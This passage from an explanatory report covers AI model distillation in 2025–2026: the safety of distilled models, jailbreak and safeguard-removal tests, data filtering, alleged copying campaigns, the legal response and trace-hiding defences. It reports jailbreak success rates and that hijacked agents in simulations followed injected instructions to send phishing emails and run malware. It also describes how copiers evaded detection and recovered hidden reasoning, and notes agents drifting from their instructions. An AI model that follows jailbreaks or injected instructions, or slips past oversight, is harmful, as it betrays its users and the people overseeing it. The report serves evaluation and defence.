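*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested all six distilled models in Chinese and reported more encouraging results. Their accuracy in recognising risky content was slightly lower than that of the models they were built on (74.0 percent, down from 76.2), but the share of harmful responses fell from 5.6 to 3.1 percent. The models' starting points probably explain much of the disagreement with Zhou and colleagues. DeepSeek built five of the six on models with little or no training in refusing, so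 R1's answers could teach them some caution. The sixth was based on Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained to refuse, so it had more caution to lose.

In the Chinese study, extra safety training then raised the students' accuracy in recognising risky content to 83.1 percent and reduced harmful responses to 1.6 percent. A student's developer can therefore choose to add refusals that the teacher's answers did not supply.

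Training a student model on its teacher's safe answers does not always make it safe. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), students trained on R1's safe responses still gave harmful ones. The researchers traced the problem to the reasoning that preceded R1's answers. In some traces the reasoning never identified the request as harmful, and in others it went back and forth before reaching a refusal. A student trained on such traces learns the indecision along with the refusal, and may comply with a new harmful request. Safety classifiers had difficulty detecting the milder cases because nothing in them was harmful in itself.

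### Direct requests and determined users

A model that refuses a plain request may still comply when someone uses a jailbreak, a technique for getting round its refusals. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, measured this for three DeepSeek models and several American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. As an agent, R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. In simulations, some of the diverted agents sent phishing emails or ran malware.

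According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's API, so the tests bypassed any filters on DeepSeek's own service. That is the right test for misuse, because someone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out, but it makes the comparison with closed American models less even. The US Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to look carefully at how the agency chose its comparisons.

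One of the American models evaluated, gpt-oss, has open weights. TechRepublic puts the American models' compliance at 5 to 12 percent, so a developer can apparently train an open model to resist common jailbreaks. The contrast with DeepSeek may therefore reflect how much effort each company put into safety more than whether it released the weights. DeepSeek's main models also aren't copies in the sense that Vicuna was, so the results cannot show the effect of copying.

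By 2026 the leading Chinese open models refused almost every direct harmful request, but attacks could bypass their safeguards. FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro shortly after Moonshot released the weights. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4 percent when the researchers attacked its safeguards. *Security Stress Test*, also from FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request, but that attacks on its safeguards succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time and barely reduced the model's skill in biology, chemistry and programming.

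Direct requests are a reasonable test of what a curious or careless user will get, but a poor test of what someone with a harmful plan will get.

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, helped with hacking without a jailbreak. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test in July by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testers asked K3 to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. They also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from doing either. It scored 32 percent on the exploits and reached step 17 of the network attack on average, finishing the attack in one of ten attempts.

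The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The test therefore shows that K3 was worse at hacking, but not whether it would be less useful to a criminal, who would get K3 as it is and the American models with their safeguards on.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at writing exploits. This is plausible if the teacher model refused to write them. Its refusals would then have limited what K3 could do, even though K3 did not learn to refuse.

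### How much the refusals were holding back

The harm from losing refusals depends on what the model knows. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, combines the two in one number. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and $c$ the share of dangerous biology requests that it complies with. Its effective dangerous capability is

$$E = a \times c,$$

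and the safety gap is the amount by which $E$ rises when someone removes the safeguards:

$$\text{safety gap} = E_{\text{without}} - E_{\text{with}}.$$

Suppose a small model answers 40 percent of the questions correctly and a large one 80 percent. Removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10 to 90 percent in both. Effective capability, which is accuracy multiplied by compliance, then rises from 4 to 36 percent in the small model and from 8 to 72 percent in the large one. Removing equally strong safeguards therefore adds twice as much effective capability to the large model.

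FAR.AI found this pattern in five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger models had more knowledge, and compliance rose sharply after the researchers removed the safeguards, so removing them made a bigger difference as model size increased. The measure is rough because guessing alone produces a positive score, and choosing the right option is much easier than planning or carrying out laboratory work.

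Still, the result suggests that weak refusals matter more in recent student models than in Vicuna, which had little dangerous knowledge to reveal.

### Dangerous skills from harmless answers

Even if a model's safeguards block every dangerous answer, training other models on its harmless answers may still make them better at dangerous tasks. In January 2026, researchers reported that training open models this way closed about 40 percent of the gap between them and an unrestricted model on hazardous chemistry tasks.

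A filter that checks answers one by one may find nothing dangerous, because each answer may be harmless. The student model still gains competence in the subject, which people can use well or badly. To prevent that, a provider would have to refuse ordinary questions from students and industrial chemists, and its model would lose most of its value in the field.

The safeguards did reduce how much the students gained, and about 60 percent of the gap remained. Scores on such tasks are also weak evidence of whether anyone could do the work in a real laboratory. Providers can slow the transfer of a dangerous capability by filtering answers, but they cannot rely on filtering to contain it. To do better, they have to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, even when each answer is innocent.

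### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The developer of an open model, unlike the teacher's owner, can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Casper and colleagues favour acting this early because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) makes the same point and adds that most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering of their training data.

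The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and removed material related to biological threats from the data for some of them. To find this material, they used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version, used only in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that put back the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

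The filtered models knew much less about the unwanted topics and performed as well as the unfiltered one on other topics. They were also hard to retrain, which matters more for open weights. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

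That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and a well-funded group could use more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes a model's knowledge of a subject but not its ability to reason about information it is given, and that ability has become much easier to copy since 2023.

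It may be possible to make relearning harder still. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and periodically adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical research as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With both methods, a model with 1 billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. Encouragingly, larger models lost less of their other knowledge for a given amount of protection, though the experiment was tiny by the standards of current open models.

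Filtering also has drawbacks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also removes good text. The paper also cites findings that models trained on less of the unwanted material can be harder to teach to refuse correctly in that subject. A model that has read little about a hazard may not recognise a dangerous question about it.

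The same paper mentions an experiment in which distillation protected against misuse. Researchers first trained a teacher to suppress certain knowledge, then trained a new student from scratch on the teacher's outputs. The student did as well as a model trained only on benign data, and it did not acquire the knowledge that the teacher never expressed. This protection is unlikely to extend to ordinary copies, because a copier usually starts from a base model already trained on most of the web.

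### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on one of the largest open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that as the company scaled up this training, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting security flaws, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

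It then compared versions trained with and without the removed data. The test asked for working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. The version with the data solved 90.5 percent and the released version 81.0 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the data therefore prevented only

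$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33} = 17\%$$

of the increase from one model to the next.

Filtering probably achieved so much less here than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the existing K3, so it could not remove what K3 had already learned. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas the biology test required specialised facts that a model is unlikely to work out for itself. Filtering should therefore protect better against misuse that requires rare knowledge than against misuse that requires a common skill.

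The steep rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro also shows that an open model can become good at hacking within about three months through its developer's own training, even if a teacher model refuses to help. Moonshot defended the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that defenders need such tools too, for example to check old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the second argument seriously but points out that nobody outside the company can verify the first, because it rests on an internal test.

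Moonshot filtered its data voluntarily, and someone trying to copy a dangerous skill can start from a different base model. The protection is therefore only as good as the filtering done by the least careful developer of a strong open model.

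## 2025 and 2026: copying on a large scale, and the legal response

The Vicuna team took its ChatGPT conversations from a public website and named the source. By 2026, American companies were accusing Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers through accounts opened under false identities. If the accusations are true, anyone who can query a model can collect its answers even when the owner tries to stop them, which is the first step of the argument against relying on the API. But outsiders can check only parts of the accusations, and the law gives the owners less help than the word "theft" suggests.

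### From suspicion to published figures

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. It told reporters it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but it published no evidence. By April 2026, some people in Washington treated the accusation as fact. In written testimony for a House committee, the policy analyst Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. DeepSeek's team had conceded only that the web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

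OpenAI was more specific in a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February 2026. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), it accused DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to "free-ride" on American models and linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that these employees had written code to access the models. Google reported that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, which is more than Vicuna's 70,000 conversations but only about an eighth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

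The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), followed on 23 February. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests were after | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to individual researchers; shared payment methods and synchronised traffic |
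| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek accounts for only 1 percent of the exchanges, but its requests show different ways to use Claude in training another model. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, and those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek sent too few requests to grade a large training run, which is consistent with Nathan Lambert's doubt that developers rely on the strongest closed models for grading. Other requests gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out reasoning that might have led to it. The result can serve as a reasoning trace even when the model's owner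 hides the real one, although Claude makes it up after the fact.

The largest campaign came to light in June. In a letter to two senators, which a news report carried by Euronext describes, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Spread evenly over those 45 days, that comes to

$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000}{45 \times 25{,}000} \approx 26$$

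exchanges per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but a simple limit on each account would not have stopped the campaign. It also began two months after Anthropic had announced new detection systems and stricter checks on some types of account. Those measures may have made copying more expensive, but they had not prevented it.

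Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reviews the period from December 2025 to August 2026. According to a news report on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, the labs whose attacks Anthropic had disrupted included seven based in China, among them Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. Alibaba's campaign was the largest.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

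Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers get it through resellers, who use large networks of accounts on Anthropic's own API and on the cloud companies that also offer Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned some accounts, others took their place within hours, according to Just Security.

Few of the prompts would look suspicious on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a request that Claude act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which an ordinary customer might well write. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

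Recognising that somebody is collecting training data is easier than identifying them. To identify the operators, Anthropic compared network addresses, metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies told it that they had seen the same actors. It expresses "high confidence" in all three attributions. In the MiniMax case, Anthropic watched the operators move nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is weak evidence on its own, because many legitimate customers also switch to a new model at once. The match with MiniMax's product plans is stronger evidence, and metadata leading to named employees would be stronger still.

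The counts of exchanges are less certain than the identities of the accused companies. The resellers deliberately mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic had to judge which requests came from the copiers. Employees of an accused company may also have used Claude to write software, which breaks Anthropic's regional rules but doesn't produce a copy unless someone trains a model on the results.

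### What outsiders can check

Only Anthropic and its partners have the logs. An outsider can read MiniMax's product plans and the profiles of Moonshot's staff, but cannot compare them with metadata that Anthropic has not published. Testing the finished models does not settle whether their developers queried Claude directly. If a Chinese model writes like Claude, its developer may have queried Claude, bought other people's conversations or trained on web pages that contain Claude's answers. Buying conversations resembles using ShareGPT, except that the developer pays for them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct collection.

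Chinese developers' own publications provide some independent evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, and AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper, co-written by researchers at the delivery company Meituan, describes training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents.

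These papers show that Chinese groups, including Alibaba, have trained models on the answers of American ones. They are not evidence that anyone used false accounts or collected millions of exchanges. The researchers published their methods under their own names, much as the Alpaca and Vicuna teams did, which suggests that they thought they had nothing to hide.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

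The US government backed the accusations in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on 8 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In the advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

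The agencies describe much the same methods as Anthropic and add some others. Copiers used services that pass requests on to many providers and hide who sent them, and software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also checked whether the provider had tampered with the answers.

The advisory is much weaker on which models were used to train which copies. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve came out after R1. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash that spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August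 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so these three came out after even the period the agencies give.

The list could at most apply to the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released under the same names during 2025. But the agencies explicitly include the R1 of early 2025 among the models DeepSeek trained this way, and the only listed models that could have been used for it are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative. GPT-4o was far behind R1 in competition mathematics, so its answers cannot explain R1's reasoning. OpenAI's o1, the obvious candidate for R1's teacher, is not on the list.

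The entry for Moonshot is odd in other ways. It lists both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for the same Google model. It also lists gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly, so Moonshot would not have needed an OpenAI account to collect the model's answers.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. They are right that the figure understates the total, but DeepSeek's technical report presented it as the cost of the final training run only, excluding earlier research and experiments.

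The agencies' most important claim for policy is that distillation is the "core" of how these companies develop AI, rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor guide to how much distillation matters. A few billion tokens would be a tiny fraction of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3's base model. The thousand traces used to train s1 were even less data, yet they changed that model a great deal. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article that supports sanctions, acknowledged after the first disclosures that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular lab.

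A list with such errors adds little independent support to what the companies had already reported. The errors don't mean that the campaigns didn't happen, though, and the agencies may have intelligence they can't publish.

### The replies, and the accusers' own interests

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot did not answer a request for comment. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's June letter.

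Chinese officials have been more forthcoming. At talks in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. In September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies had published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories. But the documents that Reuters reviewed do not tell companies to distil American models, so they do not prove the official knowledge that the US agencies consider likely.

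The accusers stand to gain from being believed, because open-weight models compete with their products at much lower prices. Anthropic would also profit from restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, which it supports and uses the campaigns to defend. The restrictions would look futile if Chinese companies had caught up through their own ingenuity. Anthropic argues, perhaps correctly, that they caught up in significant part by copying, and that copying on this scale itself takes advanced chips.

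American developers are also in an awkward position to sue over copying, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking, and face many lawsuits over it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The developers have copied one another too. Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, said that AI companies generally distil other AI companies' models, and he answered "Partly" when asked whether his own company, xAI, had done this to OpenAI.

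### Whether terms of use can stop a copier

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. The first copiers respected such terms, at least in form. The Alpaca and Vicuna teams both offered their models for non-commercial research only, citing OpenAI's terms as one reason. The Vicuna team made its public demonstration subject to three sets of rules: Meta's licence for LLaMA, OpenAI's terms for data generated by its models, and ShareGPT's privacy practices.

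It is unclear whom OpenAI's terms bound, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. The people who posted their conversations on ShareGPT had accepted the terms, but someone who downloaded those conversations without an OpenAI account had not. Someone who later downloaded Vicuna might never have heard of the terms.

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley examined such clauses in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. They thought developers had good reason not to sue, because copyright probably does not cover a model's output. A developer may therefore have nothing to license, and a court might see the contract as an attempt to create a copyright by other means. They expected clauses against competition to be even harder to enforce than clauses against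 harmful use.

American courts have ruled both ways on that kind of contract. In 1996 a federal appeals court enforced a licence that forbade commercial use of a database of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. In 2022 a different appeals court rejected a claim against Google by Genius, a lyrics website whose terms forbade commercial copying. Genius accused Google of taking its transcriptions but did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was in substance a copyright claim, which only federal copyright law can decide. An AI company suing over its model's answers would argue that its case resembles the 1996 one, and the copier would cite Genius. If the AI company won, it would still have to enforce the judgment against a business with most of its staff and assets in China.

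### Copyright, trade secrets and computer fraud

Copyright itself is the weakest legal ground for action against copiers. A copier never sees the model's code, and an AI system can't be an author under American law. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that a model's answers are protected only where a human contributed enough to them. Any rights in an answer may well belong to the customer, because OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights OpenAI has in the output. Sokhansanj warns that a new property right in answers would let AI companies control later uses of text they did not write. He also finds patents a poor fit, since studying a model's answers doesn't by itself reproduce a patented method.

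Trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers. The companies' best argument is that thousands of coordinated accounts can be used to collect more information than any single customer could. An American appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman*, where a competitor had copied insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. However, those quotes came from a proprietary database, and the case also involved copied software.

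Sokhansanj thinks the case would be different if copiers had obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities, and he sees no evidence that they have. The facts are less clear than he suggests, because Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and the US agencies list extracting reasoning among the copiers' advanced tactics. If a copier recovered the actual hidden text, the model's owner would have a much better claim than if the model had only invented a plausible substitute.

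The most promising law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. Breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Act bans entering parts of a system that are closed to the user, not using the open parts for an improper purpose. A customer who trains a model on answers from a valid account is therefore probably safe, but someone who returns under a false name after Anthropic has banned them is much less so. Sokhansanj compares such a return to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get past a state website's login.

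Whichever of these routes an owner takes, American law does little to protect a model's answers but offers some protection for the account system that controls access to them. An owner who wants legal help must therefore first restrict access, detect the copier and close its account, so that if it returns it is clearly evading the ban.

### What Washington had done by December 2026

The White House's first action was a memorandum on 23 April 2026, in which Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. He promised to share information with the companies, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. Anthropic warned that copies would lack protections against bioweapons and cyberattacks, while Kratsios, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal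 AI secrets* (2026), worried about losing the safeguards that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A day later, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A writer at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, called the memo "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would frighten any Chinese lab.

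Any penalties would come from Congress. The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify those who carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the fraudulent accounts, and to publish a list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The president could also freeze their property, but would not have to. An article in Just Security defends this discretion on the grounds that the United States can bargain with a threat only if it can choose not to carry it out.

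The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would require $35 million in spending through 2031. Congress could enact the bill by attaching it to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. But the distillation bill was still not law on 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

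A newer, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced it in October. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, the institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange among developers of open models. The government still had no agreed definition six months after the White House condemned the practice.

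*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the US government had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put any of the accused labs on the Entity List for it. The strongest measure that autumn was a Commerce Department rule on chips. Since 19 November, it has required licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The rule makes training harder whether or not the developer copies another model.

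Antitrust law is a more modest legal obstacle. To spot a campaign spread over several providers, the providers need to share information about suspicious accounts, but their lawyers worry about what the law lets competitors tell each other. Bloomberg reported in April that this uncertainty was limiting cooperation among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An article in Just Security recommends that the government issue guidance like the 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing cybersecurity information. Sokhansanj, who opposes most new restrictions, also supports such guidance.

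### Lambert's objection to the word "attack"

In May 2026, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert called "distillation attacks" a "horrible term". He thinks nobody should extract information that a developer did not mean to reveal, and that stopping this matters for America's lead in AI. He objects to the Chinese companies' use of false identities and jailbreaks, and would call that abuse or jailbreaking. Distillation itself is an everyday technique. Nvidia largely distilled its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight ones, and Lambert's own institute, Ai2, trained its Olmo models on the output of both open and closed models. He believes most start-ups and research groups have distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree. The companies behind those models rarely enforced their terms against them.

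Lambert fears that laws against "distillation" will hurt American researchers and small companies more than Chinese labs, which may well ignore them. No bill would ban open models outright, but legal uncertainty about models built on copied answers could have nearly the same effect. The concern has some basis, since two House committees opened an investigation in April that covers the use of Chinese models in American products as well as the copying. Lambert estimates that building replacements for the Chinese models and getting people to adopt them would take more than six months, during which many researchers would move to closed systems or other fields.

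Congress has partly accepted his distinction. In June, Huizenga drafted an amendment that describes model training as legitimate research if it follows the model owner's terms of service or other contracts (House Rules Committee, 2026). That protects licensed distillation, but it also lets the owner decide what is legitimate. Terms that courts might not enforce would then help determine whom the government investigates and sanctions.

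The distinction works well for deciding whom to punish, but much less well for controlling misuse. Once the weights are public, the safeguards on a copy trained with the owner's permission are no more enforceable than those on a copy trained through 25,000 false accounts. A developer can also train on an open-weight teacher's answers without any account, as happened with the Nemotron models. If a Chinese lab copies a skill from Claude and releases the weights, others can copy the skill from that model legally and in private, and sanctions against the first lab would not affect them.

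## 2026: technical defences against copying

American law protects a model owner's account system better than the model's answers, so an owner who wants to prevent copying has to rely mostly on its own software. The most encouraging evidence that this can work is Anthropic's estimate, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), that new methods have cut the data copiers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI described similar defences in November. Both companies focus mostly on protecting reasoning traces, which teach a student model far more than final answers do.

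### Summaries in place of full traces

A provider can hide its model's reasoning or show customers only a summary. To measure how much a summary reduces the value of the data, Anthropic trained student models on reasoning traces from its own Claude Opus 4.8. It tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software for models to fix. Training on full traces gave a score of 80.4 percent and training on summarised traces 71.8 percent, according to 许's report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

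The difference comes to 43 problems out of 500. Its standard error is below 3 percentage points, so luck in the test is an unlikely explanation. How well summaries protect a model, however, depends on what the student could do before training. If its initial score was $s$, summaries gave it this share of the improvement that full traces gave:

$$\frac{71.8 - s}{80.4 - s}.$$

The share is 79 percent for a student that started at 40 percent, where summaries protect very little, but only 17 percent for one that started at 70 percent. Both students still solved more than 70 percent of the problems after training on summaries.

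OpenAI got a similar result in a field that matters more for misuse. It trained students on programming and defensive security tasks, first by fine-tuning and then with a little reinforcement learning. OpenAI worries that skills learned from such tasks also help attackers. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students given the exact traces did better than students given summaries. Both companies were testing their own protections, but their results fit the OpenThoughts experiment, in which students learned much less from shortened traces.

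Hiding reasoning traces also disadvantages honest customers. O'Shei, who objects to the practice, points out that they pay for the hidden tokens and use the traces to supervise long automated tasks. A trace often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, which a summary may leave out. Someone who sees that sign in time can stop the agent before it deletes or damages anything.

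Hiding traces also doesn't conceal an agent's actions. When Claude edits a customer's files or calls a program on the customer's computer, the customer necessarily sees each step, and MiniMax mainly requested this kind of work. A copier can also still ask the model to make up an explanation for a finished answer, as DeepSeek allegedly did.

### Keeping the hidden traces hidden

In August, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that researchers had found a way to recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, and that the companies had since fixed the fault.

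Hidden traces are exposed to such attacks because they pass through the customer's program. Claude's API returns each trace as an encrypted "thinking block", which the program sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This restriction also protects honest customers, because a trace may contain private information and people sometimes share or leak transcripts.

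The check breaks some legitimate software. Programs that run long tasks often shorten the conversation to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through, and these edits now cause errors. Developers can set the API to drop the affected blocks instead, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic offers alternatives to the most common edits and advises developers to treat dropping blocks as a stopgap.

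To limit disruption, the company first applied the check to accounts created since 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. Older accounts are exempt on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but the check covers all accounts on the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's API does much the same, according to O'Shei. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check for leaked reasoning in what a model sends to outside tools. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI's report of 20 November, presents these measures as one layer of defence, alongside model training, campaign detection and enforcement against the accounts involved.

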